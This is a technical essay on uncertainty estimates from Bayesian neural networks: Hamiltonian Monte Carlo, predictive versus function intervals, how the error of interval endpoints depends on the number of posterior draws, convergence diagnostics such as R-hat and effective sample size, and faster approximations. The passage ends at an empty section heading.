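# Uncertainty from sampled Bayesian neural networks: few draws, many draws and faster alternatives to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

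## Bayesian neural networks, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and predictive intervals

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights. Ordinary training finds a single set of weights that fits the data well, so the network gives one answer for each new input, with no indication of whether the training data included many similar cases or none. The Bayesian version uses every set of weights that is plausible given the data, counting each in proportion to its plausibility. The spread of their predictions for a new input measures how much uncertainty the data leave about the answer.

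No formula gives the posterior distribution over the weights of a network of useful size, so people approximate it. The usual reference method is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an algorithm that moves through the space of possible weights and collects sets of weights in proportion to their plausibility. Each set is one draw, which this literature also calls a "sample", so "few samples" means few posterior draws, not few training examples. A single draw can take thousands of passes over the training data, so people often stop at a few hundred draws, or at ten.

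Simon Duane and three colleagues published HMC in 1987, under the name Hybrid Monte Carlo, for simulations of quarks and the forces between them. Radford Neal of the University of Toronto applied it to neural networks. His *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method* (1992) showed that the algorithm could approximate a network's true predictive distribution "arbitrarily closely", whereas earlier work had used a Gaussian approximation to the distribution over the weights. His doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, published as a book in 1996, then showed that HMC works better than methods that move by small random steps. It also reported good results from large networks on small datasets, a combination that usually leads to overfitting.

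### From weights to predictions

Let $w$ be a network's weights and $D$ the training data. The *prior*, $p(w)$, is a distribution describing which weights are plausible before seeing the data. Most people use independent Gaussians centred on zero, though the justification is weak. Goan and Fookes (2020), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, concede that a meaningful prior is hard to specify for a black box, and they rely on the observation that weights in trained networks tend to be small and roughly centred on zero. The choice still matters, because a prior over weights also determines a prior over the functions the network computes. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, drew random functions from networks with 1,000 hidden units and found that raising the standard deviation of the input weights from 1 to 5 made the functions much more wiggly.

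The *likelihood*, $p(D \mid w)$, is the probability of the observed data if the weights were $w$. In regression the usual assumption is that each observation $y$ equals the network's output $f_w(x)$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the *posterior*, the distribution over weights once the data have had their effect:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(w)\,p(D \mid w)}{p(D)}$$

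Computing $p(D)$, the denominator in Bayes' rule, requires integrating prior times likelihood over all possible weights, which is infeasible for a network with thousands of them. HMC doesn't need $p(D)$ because it only compares one set of weights with another, and $p(D)$ cancels in the comparison.

To predict the outcome $y_*$ at a new input $x_*$, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, each with its posterior probability as weight. The result is the *posterior predictive distribution*:

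$$p(y_* \mid x_*, D) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y_* \mid x_*, w_s)$$

The sum on the right replaces the integral with an average over $S$ draws $w_1, \dots, w_S$ from the posterior. In classification this is an average of class probabilities. In regression it is a mixture of $S$ bell curves, one per draw, and the mixture need not be bell-shaped itself. A short run estimates the edges of a 90% interval less accurately than the average prediction, because the edges depend on the few draws in the tails while the average uses all of them.

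### Two kinds of interval

NumPyro's *Example*, from the manual of a probabilistic programming library, uses a regression network with two hidden layers of five units each. Its 45 weights all have standard normal priors, and the noise level is also unknown and has its own prior. The training data are 100 points on a wavy curve, with inputs between −1 and 1. The sampler is NUTS, a version of HMC that sets its path length automatically, and it runs 1,000 warm-up steps and then 2,000 draws.

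To plot a 90% band, the code computes the network's output at a given input for each of the 2,000 draws and adds random noise of the size that this draw implies. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the noisy values form a *predictive interval*, which should contain a new observation nine times in ten. The same percentiles without the noise form a *function interval*, which holds 90% of the posterior's values for the underlying curve.

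The function interval can be much narrower than the predictive interval. In an invented example, the 2,000 noise-free outputs at an input in the middle of the data have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. The function interval then reaches about 0.16 either side of the centre. Variances add, so the predictive interval reaches $1.645 \times \sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2}$, or about 0.52. At an input beyond the data, such as 1.3, the outputs of different draws might have a standard deviation of 0.6. With the same noise, the function interval reaches 0.99 and the predictive interval 1.10.

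The sum under the square root holds the two sources of uncertainty. The noise term is what machine-learning papers call aleatoric uncertainty, and it would remain even if someone knew the right weights exactly. The disagreement between draws is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, and more data would shrink it. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, write the split as the law of total variance:

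$$\mathrm{Var}(y_* \mid x_*, D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\big(\mathrm{Var}(y_* \mid x_*, w)\big)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{w \mid D}\big(\mathbb{E}(y_* \mid x_*, w)\big)}_{\text{lack of knowledge}}$$

With $S$ draws, the first term is the average of the $S$ noise variances and the second is the variance of the $S$ noise-free outputs. Classification has a similar split. The entropy of the averaged class probabilities measures total uncertainty, the average entropy of the separate draws measures noise, and the difference between the two measures how much the predictions vary across draws. The division between noise and ignorance is partly a modelling choice. For example, a die roll is much less random under a model that includes the motion of the hand than under one that leaves it out.

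When methods are compared by their predictive intervals, noise can hide a bad approximation. If a fast method halves the spread of the function in the invented example, from 0.1 to 0.05, its function interval is wrong by a factor of two, but its predictive interval only moves from 0.52 to 0.50. A test of ordinary size on noisy observations would not detect that change. Beyond the data, the same halving cuts the predictive interval from 1.10 to 0.70. Only predictive intervals can be checked on real data, which contain noisy observations and never the noise-free curve.

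### One iteration of HMC

HMC borrows its picture from mechanics. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, asks the reader to think of a frictionless puck that slides over a hilly surface. The puck's position is the current set of weights. The height of the surface, the potential energy, is the negative logarithm of prior times likelihood:

$$U(w) = -\log\big(p(w)\,p(D \mid w)\big)$$

For a regression network with Gaussian priors and a known noise level, $U$ is, up to a constant, the usual training loss of squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Ordinary training looks for weights that minimize this loss, while HMC has to explore the whole posterior and spend time in each region in proportion to its probability.

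Each iteration begins by drawing a momentum $r$, one number per weight, from a Gaussian, so the weights start moving in a random direction at a random speed. Without a fresh momentum each time, the total energy $H(w, r) = U(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j r_j^2$ would stay nearly constant, and the sampler could never reach weights whose potential energy $U(w)$ is well above the total it started with.

Next the algorithm simulates the slide. A computer cannot follow the motion continuously, so it takes $L$ *leapfrog steps* of size $\varepsilon$, each made of three updates:

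$$r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \varepsilon\, r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$$

Each leapfrog step updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step, and then the momentum by another half step, using the gradient at the new weights. Backpropagation computes the gradient $\nabla U$, as in ordinary training. However, ordinary training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, while standard HMC sums the contributions of every training example at every leapfrog step, which accounts for nearly all of the computation. The last half step of one leapfrog step uses the same gradient as the first half step of the next, so a path of $L$ steps needs $L + 1$ gradients.

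At the end of the path the algorithm decides whether to keep the new weights. In an exact simulation the energy would be the same at both ends. The finite steps introduce an error, and the algorithm accepts the end point $(w^*, r^*)$ with probability

$$\min\big(1,\ \exp(H(w, r) - H(w^*, r^*))\big)$$

In one of Neal's examples, a two-dimensional Gaussian with a correlation of 0.95, the energy had risen by 0.41 after 25 steps, which gives an acceptance probability of 0.66. If the algorithm rejects the end point, it uses the old weights again as the next draw. Repeating this procedure produces a sequence of draws called a *chain*.

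### Step size, path length and warm-up

How well HMC works depends on the step size $\varepsilon$ and the path length $\varepsilon L$. For a Gaussian posterior, the leapfrog simulation is stable as long as $\varepsilon$ stays below twice the standard deviation in the narrowest direction. In Neal's two-dimensional example, that standard deviation is about 0.22, and the simulation becomes unstable at a step size of 0.45. Above the limit, the energy error grows exponentially along the path and the algorithm rejects almost every proposal. Well below the limit, the draws are fine but take more computation than necessary.

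Path length determines how far apart successive draws are. A random walk of $n$ steps typically covers a distance proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, while an HMC path keeps its direction and covers a distance proportional to $n$. Neal compared the two on a 100-dimensional Gaussian whose standard deviations ran from 0.01 to 1.00, using 150 leapfrog steps of about 0.013 each for HMC. For the same computing effort, the HMC estimates of the means had roughly a tenth of the error of the random-walk estimates, except in the few narrowest directions. A path that is too long eventually turns back towards its starting point. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) deals with this by doubling the path, forwards or backwards in time, until its two ends begin to approach each other. The statistics program Stan limits this by default to ten doublings, or 1,023 leapfrog steps per draw.

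The main attraction of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is that large steps and rough simulation do not bias the result. Leapfrog steps of any size are exactly reversible and exactly preserve volume. Neal uses these two properties to prove that the accept-or-reject step leaves the posterior unchanged, meaning that if the current weights are a draw from the posterior, so are the next ones.

An HMC chain usually starts at random weights or at a trained network, and its first draws reflect that starting point. HMC is exact only in the limit of an infinitely long run, so Neal averages predictions only over iterations after the chain has approximately converged. The earlier iterations are called the *warm-up*, and their draws are discarded. Software also uses the warm-up for tuning. *MCMC Sampling*, a chapter of Stan's reference manual, describes three stages. A short first stage moves the chain to where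 most of the probability lies, using a rough step size. Over a series of lengthening windows, the sampler then estimates how widely each parameter varies and scales its moves to match. A short final stage sets the step size, by default so that the sampler accepts about 80% of proposals.

Even after warm-up, successive draws resemble each other. *Mixing* is how quickly a chain gets around the whole posterior, and the *effective sample size* is the number of independent draws that would carry the same information as the chain's correlated ones. A thousand draws from a slowly mixing chain may have an effective sample size of twenty. A chain can also look healthy but have missed part of the posterior. If the posterior has several separate regions of high probability, HMC is as likely as any other method that moves locally to stay in the one where it started. If some region needs a smaller step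 size than the one chosen during warm-up, the chain may never enter it, even if it holds substantial probability, and Neal warns that the results can then be "drastically wrong". Both problems are likely in a neural network's posterior, so an "HMC reference" deserves some suspicion until someone has checked the chains.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is slow even for small networks. In the 2022 talk, Neal described sampling a network that predicts whether a molecule provokes a biological response, using 3,000 training cases. The network had 17,457 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each iteration took 2,500 leapfrog steps, and 4,000 iterations (ten million steps) took ten hours on one graphics card. An image classifier with 239,370 parameters took 11 days for 500 iterations.

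### The faster methods

Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. It adjusts the means and widths by gradient descent to bring the product of these Gaussians as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This doubles the number of parameters to train, and because the Gaussians are independent, they cannot represent dependence between weights.

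The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and places a Gaussian around its weights. The curvature of the loss at those weights sets the width, and higher curvature gives a narrower Gaussian. The full curvature matrix has one row per weight, which makes it too big for most networks, so practical versions simplify the matrix or apply the approximation only to the last layer.

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on at prediction time, runs the same input through the network many times, and uses the spread of the outputs as an approximation to Bayesian uncertainty.

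A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of the same network, each trained separately from a different random starting point. The procedure doesn't involve a posterior, but the copies often end up in different low-loss regions, whereas MFVI and Laplace describe only one.

Stochastic-gradient MCMC (SG-MCMC) still runs a Markov chain but needs less computation per step. It computes gradients on small batches of data and adds a calibrated amount of random noise to each update. It usually skips the accept-or-reject step, which leaves errors from finite steps and noisy gradients uncorrected. Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh published an early version, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, in 2011.

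All five methods have *approximation error* because their draws come from a distribution that is not the posterior. After convergence, HMC has *Monte Carlo error*, which comes from averaging over finitely many draws. More draws reduce Monte Carlo error but not approximation error, so a million draws from an MFVI fit give a precise estimate of the wrong distribution. It is not obvious in advance whether the Monte Carlo error of ten HMC draws is larger than the approximation error of ten thousand draws from a faster method.

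Researchers also differ on which method to treat as the standard. Haußmann and colleagues call HMC their "gold standard" for inferring the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) give the same title to deep ensembles in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey that grades methods by how well calibrated they are and how well they flag unfamiliar inputs. The two uses are compatible. HMC samples accurately from the posterior that the prior and likelihood define, but if those are poor, a method further from that posterior can predict better.

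### How to score an interval or a probability

*Coverage* is the share of test cases in which the true value falls inside the interval. A 90% predictive interval that contains 812 of 1,000 new observations has a coverage of 81% and is too narrow. Bayesian intervals are not generally guaranteed to reach their stated coverage. A 90% interval holds 90% of the posterior's probability under the model, and this matches the share of real observations it contains only under good conditions, chiefly a correct model and plenty of data. Overall coverage can also look right when intervals are too wide at easy inputs and too narrow at hard ones, because the errors offset each other. In a one-dimensional regression by Haußmann and colleagues, all four methods tested, including MFVI, came close to the stated coverage inside the range of the training data. All four were clearly off once the test included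 points outside that range.

*Interval width* matters alongside coverage because a wide enough interval can reach 100% coverage. Between two methods with the same coverage, the one with narrower intervals is better.

*Log predictive density* scores the whole distribution at once. For $N$ test cases and $S$ draws it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y_n \mid x_n, w_s)\Big)$$

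and higher is better. Papers often report its negative, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), where lower is better. The averaging over draws happens inside the logarithm, so a single draw that gave the true outcome a decent probability can rescue the score for that case. The measure punishes confident mistakes severely, and in expectation no forecast can beat the true distribution.

*Calibration error* applies mostly to classifiers. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. The usual summary, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. The result depends on the choice of bins.

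A good score on these measures is weaker evidence of a good posterior than it may seem. Haußmann and colleagues trained small classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points, one per class, after removing a square from the middle of the training data. Over ten random seeds, the average ECE was 0.066 for a single network, 0.052 for an ensemble of ten networks, and 0.032 for both MFVI and HMC. MFVI matched HMC, the reference, with much less computation, but their uncertainty maps differed. HMC's maps distinguished areas where the classes overlap from areas without data, while MFVI's maps showed the uncertainty in the empty square as noise, which more data would not reduce.

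## How the error of a mean and of a 90% interval depends on the number of draws

Suppose that, at some input, the posterior of the network's noise-free output is normal with standard deviation $s$, and that a sampler has produced $S$ independent draws, each giving one output. HMC draws are usually correlated and network posteriors are often not normal, but this idealized case shows how much error comes from having few draws alone.

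### The mean and the endpoints

The average of $S$ outputs has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{S}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the outputs. The standard error is the standard deviation of the averages around the true posterior mean if someone repeated the whole run many times with new random numbers. Ten draws give a standard error of $0.32s$ and a hundred give $0.10s$. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

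The 90% function interval runs from the 5% point of the posterior to the 95% point. To estimate the 5% point, one sorts the outputs and finds the value with 5% of them below it. However, the number of draws below the true 5% point varies from run to run. Out of 100 draws it averages five, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so three or seven would be nothing unusual. In general the share of draws below the true point has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/S}$, with $p = 0.05$. This is an error in probability. To turn it into an error in the output, one divides by the posterior density $\pi(q_p)$ at the point $q_p$, because where the posterior is thin, a small change in probability corresponds to a long distance:

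$$\text{standard error of } \hat q_p \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\pi(q_p)}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{S}}$$

For the normal posterior, the density at the 5% point is $0.103/s$ and $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}$ is 0.218, so the error of the endpoint is about $2.11\,s/\sqrt{S}$. For the same accuracy, an endpoint needs $2.11^2$, or about 4.5, times as many draws as the mean. Doss (2012), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles*, gave conditions under which the error is also approximately normal for the correlated draws of a Markov chain, and complained that people almost always report such estimates without a simulation error.

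The factor grows further out in the tails. With a normal posterior, it is 7.1 for the ends of a 95% interval and 24 for the ends of a 99% interval. *Accuracy of quantile estimation through sampling* (2016) calculates directly that about 750 draws are enough to reduce the typical error of the 2.5% point to a tenth of a standard deviation, and 200 are enough for the 25% point, close to the formula's 713 and 186.

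In *How many iterations to run and how many digits to report*, Vehtari (2020) estimated the warming trend in summer temperatures at Kilpisjärvi, in Finnish Lapland, using Stan's default of four chains of 1,000 draws each. The posterior standard deviation was 0.77 degrees per century. The Monte Carlo error was 0.012 for the mean, 0.028 for the 5% point and 0.025 for the 95% point, so the errors of the interval's endpoints were a little over twice that of the mean. When he repeated the run ten times, the 5% point sometimes rounded to 0.6 and sometimes to 0.7.

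Sewell and Arakkal (2026), in *bayesics*, found a larger gap in a regression on 25 data points. The software reported Monte Carlo errors between 0.0034 and 0.0047 for the mean of the slope, while the lower end of the slope's 95% interval had an actual error of 0.0133, roughly three to four times as large. The formula for independent draws from a normal posterior predicts a ratio of 2.7. The excess probably comes from heavier tails and correlated draws. Sewell and Arakkal warn that an endpoint can need several orders of magnitude more draws than the mean. This is possible for heavy-tailed posteriors, but it is far more than a normal posterior requires.

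### Why short runs give narrow intervals

So far the error could go either way. With few draws there is also a systematic error, and it makes intervals too narrow.

$S$ independent draws cut the posterior into $S+1$ pieces: one below the smallest draw, one above the largest, and one between each pair of neighbours. A further draw would be equally likely to land in any of them, so each piece holds $1/(S+1)$ of the posterior on average. The range from the smallest to the largest draw covers $S-1$ pieces and therefore holds, on average,

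$$\frac{S-1}{S+1}$$

of the posterior, whatever its shape. It takes 19 draws to reach 90%. With ten draws, even the full range holds only 82% on average, and this share has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points from one set of ten draws to the next.

Most software stops short of the full range. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, interpolates linearly by default, which puts the 5% point at position $1 + 0.05(S-1)$ in the sorted list. For ten draws that is position 1.45, a little less than halfway from the smallest output to the second smallest. The two endpoints are $0.9(S-1)$ positions apart, so the interval holds on average

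$$0.9 \times \frac{S-1}{S+1}$$

of the posterior. This is exact for a uniform posterior and approximate for others. At ten draws it gives 74%, against about 76% for a normal posterior. At 100 draws it gives 88%.

*PathFM* (2026) provides a check on this formula. It describes a model that forecasts time series by generating many possible paths and reading intervals off them. The paths are not posterior draws, but the arithmetic is the same. Going from 32 paths to 1,024 raised the coverage of 80% intervals by 4 percentage points across 100 test tasks. For a perfect forecaster with interpolated intervals, the formula predicts a rise of 4.7 points, from 75.2% to 79.8%. With 512 paths, the model's 90% intervals contained 86.5% of the outcomes. Under the formula, using 512 paths accounts for only about 0.4 points of that 3.5-point shortfall, so most of it must come from the model's forecasts. Better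 sampling, which *PathFM* proposes as future work, would therefore recover little of the missing coverage.

The table gives the figures for the normal posterior, whose true 90% interval extends $1.645s$ either side of the mean. The fourth column is for an interval computed from a fitted normal curve, a remedy discussed later.

| Independent draws | Error of the mean | Error of the 5% point | Error of a fitted normal endpoint | Average share held by smallest-to-largest range | Average share held by interpolated 5%–95% interval |
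|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.32s$ | $0.67s$ (rough) | $0.49s$ | 82% | 74% |
| 100 | $0.10s$ | $0.21s$ | $0.15s$ | 98% | 88% |
| 1,000 | $0.032s$ | $0.067s$ | $0.049s$ | 99.8% | 89.8% |

The quantile formula is rough at ten draws because it assumes that plenty of draws lie on both sides of the point, and on average only half a draw lies below the 5% point. For a normal posterior and the interpolated rule, the estimated 5% point scatters by about $0.48s$ and lies $0.35s$ too far inwards on average. The typical error is therefore $0.59s$, fairly close to the formula's $0.67s$, but about a third of the squared error is bias. The estimated 95% point is also biased inwards.

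### Three remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to place the 5% point at position $0.05(S+1)$ among the sorted draws instead. The interval then holds 90% of the posterior on average if the posterior is continuous and uniform, and nearly 90% for others. The position must be at least 1, which again requires at least 19 draws. With fewer, there is no lower draw to interpolate from, so the rule can only return the smallest draw.

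A second remedy is to assume a shape. One computes the mean and standard deviation of the $S$ outputs and takes the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations as the interval. Every draw now contributes to both endpoints, and the error falls to

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{S}}\sqrt{1 + \frac{1.645^2}{2}} \;\approx\; 1.53\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{S}},$$

which is worth almost twice as many draws. At ten draws this interval still holds only about 85% of a normal posterior, because the estimated mean and standard deviation are themselves uncertain. The multiplier from Student's t distribution corrects for that: with ten draws, 1.92 standard deviations either side give 90% on average.

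If the posterior is not normal, the fitted normal interval has a bias that no number of draws removes. Suppose the posterior is exponential with standard deviation $s$, so it has a lower limit at 0 and a long upper tail. Its true 90% interval runs from $0.05s$ to $3.00s$, but the fitted interval converges to $-0.64s$ to $2.64s$. The fitted interval holds 93% of the posterior, which is close to the intended 90%, but it includes impossible values below 0 and leaves out 7% of the posterior at the upper end instead of 5%. The errors would be different for a posterior with two separate peaks.

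The third remedy only helps predictive intervals, and it can help a lot. The NumPyro example described earlier adds one random noise value to each output and then takes percentiles. But the noise distribution is known once the weights and the noise level are, so there is no need to simulate it. Each draw $i$ implies a bell curve with centre $f_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. One can average the $S$ curves,

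$$\hat F(y) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\Phi\!\left(\frac{y - f_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and search numerically for the value of $y$ at which $\hat F(y) = 0.05$. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, compared this with methods that first simulate outcomes. They used a target distribution they knew exactly, moderately correlated draws and 1,000 repetitions. On a score that measures the distance between two cumulative distribution functions, the average of 150 known distributions beat a smoothed density estimate built from 20,000 simulated outcomes. On the logarithmic score, 50 were enough.

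That comparison flatters the averaging method. In their simulation all the bell curves had the same centre and differed only in width, so the draws disagreed about the size of the noise and never about the prediction. The invented regression example from earlier, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3, allows a fairer look. In the middle of the data the outputs had a standard deviation of 0.1, and beyond the data 0.6. With 100 independent draws, the typical endpoint errors are:

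| Interval at 100 draws | Middle of the data | Beyond the data |
|---|---|---|
| Function interval | 0.021 on a half-width of 0.16 (13%) | 0.127 on 0.99 (13%) |
| Predictive interval, one noise value simulated per draw | 0.067 on 0.52 (13%) | 0.142 on 1.10 (13%) |
| Predictive interval, known noise averaged | 0.011 on 0.52 (2%) | 0.097 on 1.10 (9%) |

In the middle of the data, where noise dominates, averaging cuts the error by a factor of six. Simulating noise would need about 39 times as many draws to match this. With averaging, ten draws there give a predictive interval that holds between 89% and 90% of new observations, while the function interval from the same draws holds about three quarters of the posterior. Beyond the data, where the draws differ from one another, averaging reduces the error only about as much as doubling the number of draws would. Simulating one noise value per draw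 instead of averaging makes the predictive interval as inaccurate, relative to its width, as the function interval.

Having few draws therefore affects a predictive interval less than a function interval only if noise dominates and the software uses the noise distribution. Adding many noise values to each output, instead of one, gives nearly the same result. Classifiers already avoid the extra sampling error because the usual average of class probabilities doesn't involve simulating labels. A function interval has no known noise to average over, so the options are more draws or an assumed shape for the distribution.

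### Correlated draws

HMC draws are correlated, so the effective sample size has to take the place of $S$ in the formula for the mean. Let $\rho_t$ be the correlation between draws that are $t$ steps apart in the chain. Then

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{S}{1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\rho_t}$$

If the correlation decays geometrically, so that $\rho_t = \rho^t$, the sum has a simple value and

$$\text{ESS} = S\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

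With $\rho = 0.9$, a chain of 1,000 draws estimates the mean about as precisely as 53 independent draws. The error of the mean is $0.14s$, more than four times the $0.032s$ from 1,000 independent draws.

Each stored draw of a neural network is a full set of weights that has to be kept in memory and run on every new input. Keeping only every tenth draw of that chain leaves 100 draws with a correlation of 0.35 between neighbours, equivalent to about 48 independent draws. Prediction then takes a tenth of the compute, with almost no loss of precision. Thinning does discard some information, though, and can hide convergence problems, so it is best done after the convergence checks.

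Negative correlation between successive draws reduces the error of the mean. HMC can overshoot to the far side of the posterior, so that a low draw tends to follow a high one. The effective sample size (ESS) for the mean can then exceed the number of draws. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) found in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that this benefit rarely extends to the tails, because alternating between the two sides adds little information about how far out the posterior reaches.

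They therefore compute a separate ESS for each quantile by replacing every draw with 1 if it lies below the quantile and 0 otherwise, then applying the ESS calculation to this sequence. Their *tail ESS* is the smaller of the values for the 5% and 95% points. In the Kilpisjärvi example, the 4,000 draws had an ESS of 3,945 for the mean and 2,843 for the 5% point. This difference is mild, but it can be large in posteriors with long or awkward tails, and a high ESS for the mean is then no evidence that the interval is accurate.

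### Missed modes

A posterior's modes, its separate regions of high probability, matter for prediction only if they give different outputs at the input in question. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so predictions don't suffer if a chain never visits the swapped version.

Suppose one such mode holds 5% of the posterior. The probability that every draw misses it is $0.95^{10}$, or 0.60, for ten independent draws and 0.006 for 100. If exactly one of the ten draws lands in the mode, the estimate gives it 10% of the probability instead of 5%.

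The endpoint of the interval can be uncertain even when the draws include the small mode. If that mode lies well below the main one, the 5% point falls in the gap between them, where the density is close to zero, and the error formula divides by that density. In practice the estimated endpoint jumps between the modes from run to run. If 100 draws happen to include three from the small mode, the endpoint falls in the main mode, and if they include eight, it falls in the small one.

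With a Markov chain, the chance of missing a mode may hardly depend on the number of draws. If each of four chains stays in the first mode it reaches, and has a 0.05 probability of reaching a particular small mode first, all four miss that mode with probability 0.81, however long they run. Chains that start from trained networks end up in modes that training finds easily, which may not be the modes with the most posterior probability.

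### Checking the chains

The usual check is to run several chains from different starting points and see whether they agree. R-hat, written $\hat R$, measures the agreement for one quantity at a time, such as a weight or the network's output at one input. For networks the outputs are the better choice, since two chains can hold different weights and compute the same function. With $N$ draws per chain, let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $V$ the variance of the chain means. Then

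$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{N-1}{N}W + V}{W}}$$

If the chains agree, $V$ is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. The standard version of R-hat first splits each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so a slow drift within a chain also raises it.

For decades the customary limit on R-hat was 1.1, which is lax. If three of four long chains are centred on the right value and the fourth is off by one posterior standard deviation, $s$, splitting them gives eight half-chains, two of them displaced. The variance of their means is $0.21s^2$, so R-hat is $\sqrt{1.21}$, or 1.10. Someone using the old limit could therefore accept a run in which a quarter of the draws are shifted by a standard deviation. With a limit of 1.01, Vehtari and colleagues could detect shifts of about a third of a standard deviation.

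A tighter limit doesn't help when the chains have the same mean but different spreads, because the traditional R-hat compares only the means. Vehtari and colleagues simulated this with four chains of 1,000 draws, one of which had a third of the variance of the others, as if it had stuck near the middle of the posterior. In 1,000 repetitions the traditional value always stayed well under 1.1. This is the failure that matters for intervals, because pooling one such chain with three good ones reduces the half-width of the 90% interval from $1.645s$ to about $1.51s$, so the interval holds only 87% of the posterior. If all the chains had stuck in the same way, it would hold 66%. The traditional value also fails for posteriors with very heavy tails, where the variance may be infinite and R-hat can be close to 1 even when one chain is shifted.

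In their replacement, they rank all the draws together, convert the ranks to the values a normal distribution would have at those ranks, and compute R-hat on the result, which handles heavy tails. They then repeat the calculation on each draw's distance from the median, which detects a chain that is too narrow or too wide. They report the larger of the two R-hat values.

They therefore recommend running at least four chains and using the draws only if R-hat is below 1.01 and the ESS is above 400. They also recommend that anyone who reports an interval check the tail ESS separately. They chose 400 to get an ESS of about 50 in each of the eight half-chains, because the estimates of R-hat and the ESS become unreliable below that, and not as a target for accuracy. At an ESS of 400, the mean has an error of $0.05s$, and the 5% point has an error of about $0.11s$ if its own ESS is also 400. These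 errors may or may not be small enough.

R-hat, a convergence diagnostic, doesn't measure the accuracy of an estimate. In an example from *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019), R-hat fell below 1.1 within 100 iterations, when one chain's estimate of the mean was 1.109 with a standard error of 0.111. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) advises deciding how long to continue after convergence by the accuracy needed, and early in a project a rough answer is often enough to expose a coding error. Vehtari suggests about 100 independent draws for a first look at a posterior mean and 2,000 for two significant digits. Using the same number of draws for every input doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy, so *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (Denoodt and Hess, 2026) varies the number with the input.

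Several chains can also give the same wrong answer. Vehtari and colleagues ran HMC on a small model of treatment effects in eight schools, whose posterior narrows into a funnel that is hard for the sampler to enter. With 1,000 draws from each of four chains, the ESS for one parameter was only 67, which clearly signalled a problem. They then ran 400,000 iterations per chain, discarded the first half and kept every 200th draw of the rest. R-hat and the ESS now looked fine, but the posterior mean was still more than three standard deviations from the value given by a better-behaved form of the model, because all four chains had failed to explore the same narrow region. HMC's own warnings about steps where the simulation had gone badly wrong still revealed the problem.

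### Monte Carlo error, poor mixing and approximation error

These problems need different responses. Monte Carlo error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the ESS. The formulas above give its expected size, and repeating the run with new random numbers shows how much it makes the answer vary.

Poor mixing means that the chain would eventually sample the right distribution but hasn't yet done so. This is a long-standing complaint about neural networks. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for sampling in deep learning, describes common samplers as frequently getting stuck in regions of low probability. Longer runs help, but sometimes too slowly to be useful. In the 2019 review of diagnostics, a badly mixing chain was still far from the truth after 300,000 iterations. Repeating a run from the same starting point may give the same wrong answer. Running four chains of the same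 sampler from scattered starting points revealed the problem after 2,000 iterations, with an R-hat above 16.

The approximation error of MFVI and the Laplace approximation doesn't shrink with more draws, but the formulas put it on the same scale as Monte Carlo error. If a fast method gives function intervals that are 10% too narrow, each endpoint is off by $0.16s$, and HMC needs about 165 independent draws to get its typical endpoint error that low. If the fast method halves the width, each endpoint is off by $0.82s$, and fewer than ten HMC draws are enough. For the ends of an interval, ten good HMC draws are therefore better than a bad approximation but worse than a decent one. Their error in the average prediction is smaller, at $0.32s$.

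The distinction matters most when an interval covers too little, because any of the three errors can be the cause. Weather forecasters have the same problem with ensembles, which are sets of simulations run under slightly different conditions. In *Spatially adaptive post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature* (2013), the range of a 20-simulation ensemble should have contained the observed temperature $(S-1)/(S+1) = 90.5\%$ of the time if the simulations and the weather came from the same distribution, but it did so 30.4% of the time. More simulations of the same kind could have closed only a small part of this gap, because the simulations resembled one another too closely. After a statistical correction widened the intervals from 1.4 to 5.3 degrees, coverage was 88.7%.

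An MFVI fit to a neural network can fail in the same way without any of the warnings described here, because its draws are independent and R-hat is close to 1. Finding the error requires either a long, well-mixed HMC run on the same network or test data with so little noise that an error in the function interval changes the coverage.

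## A one-dimensional regression with a gap in the data: ten methods against a long HMC run

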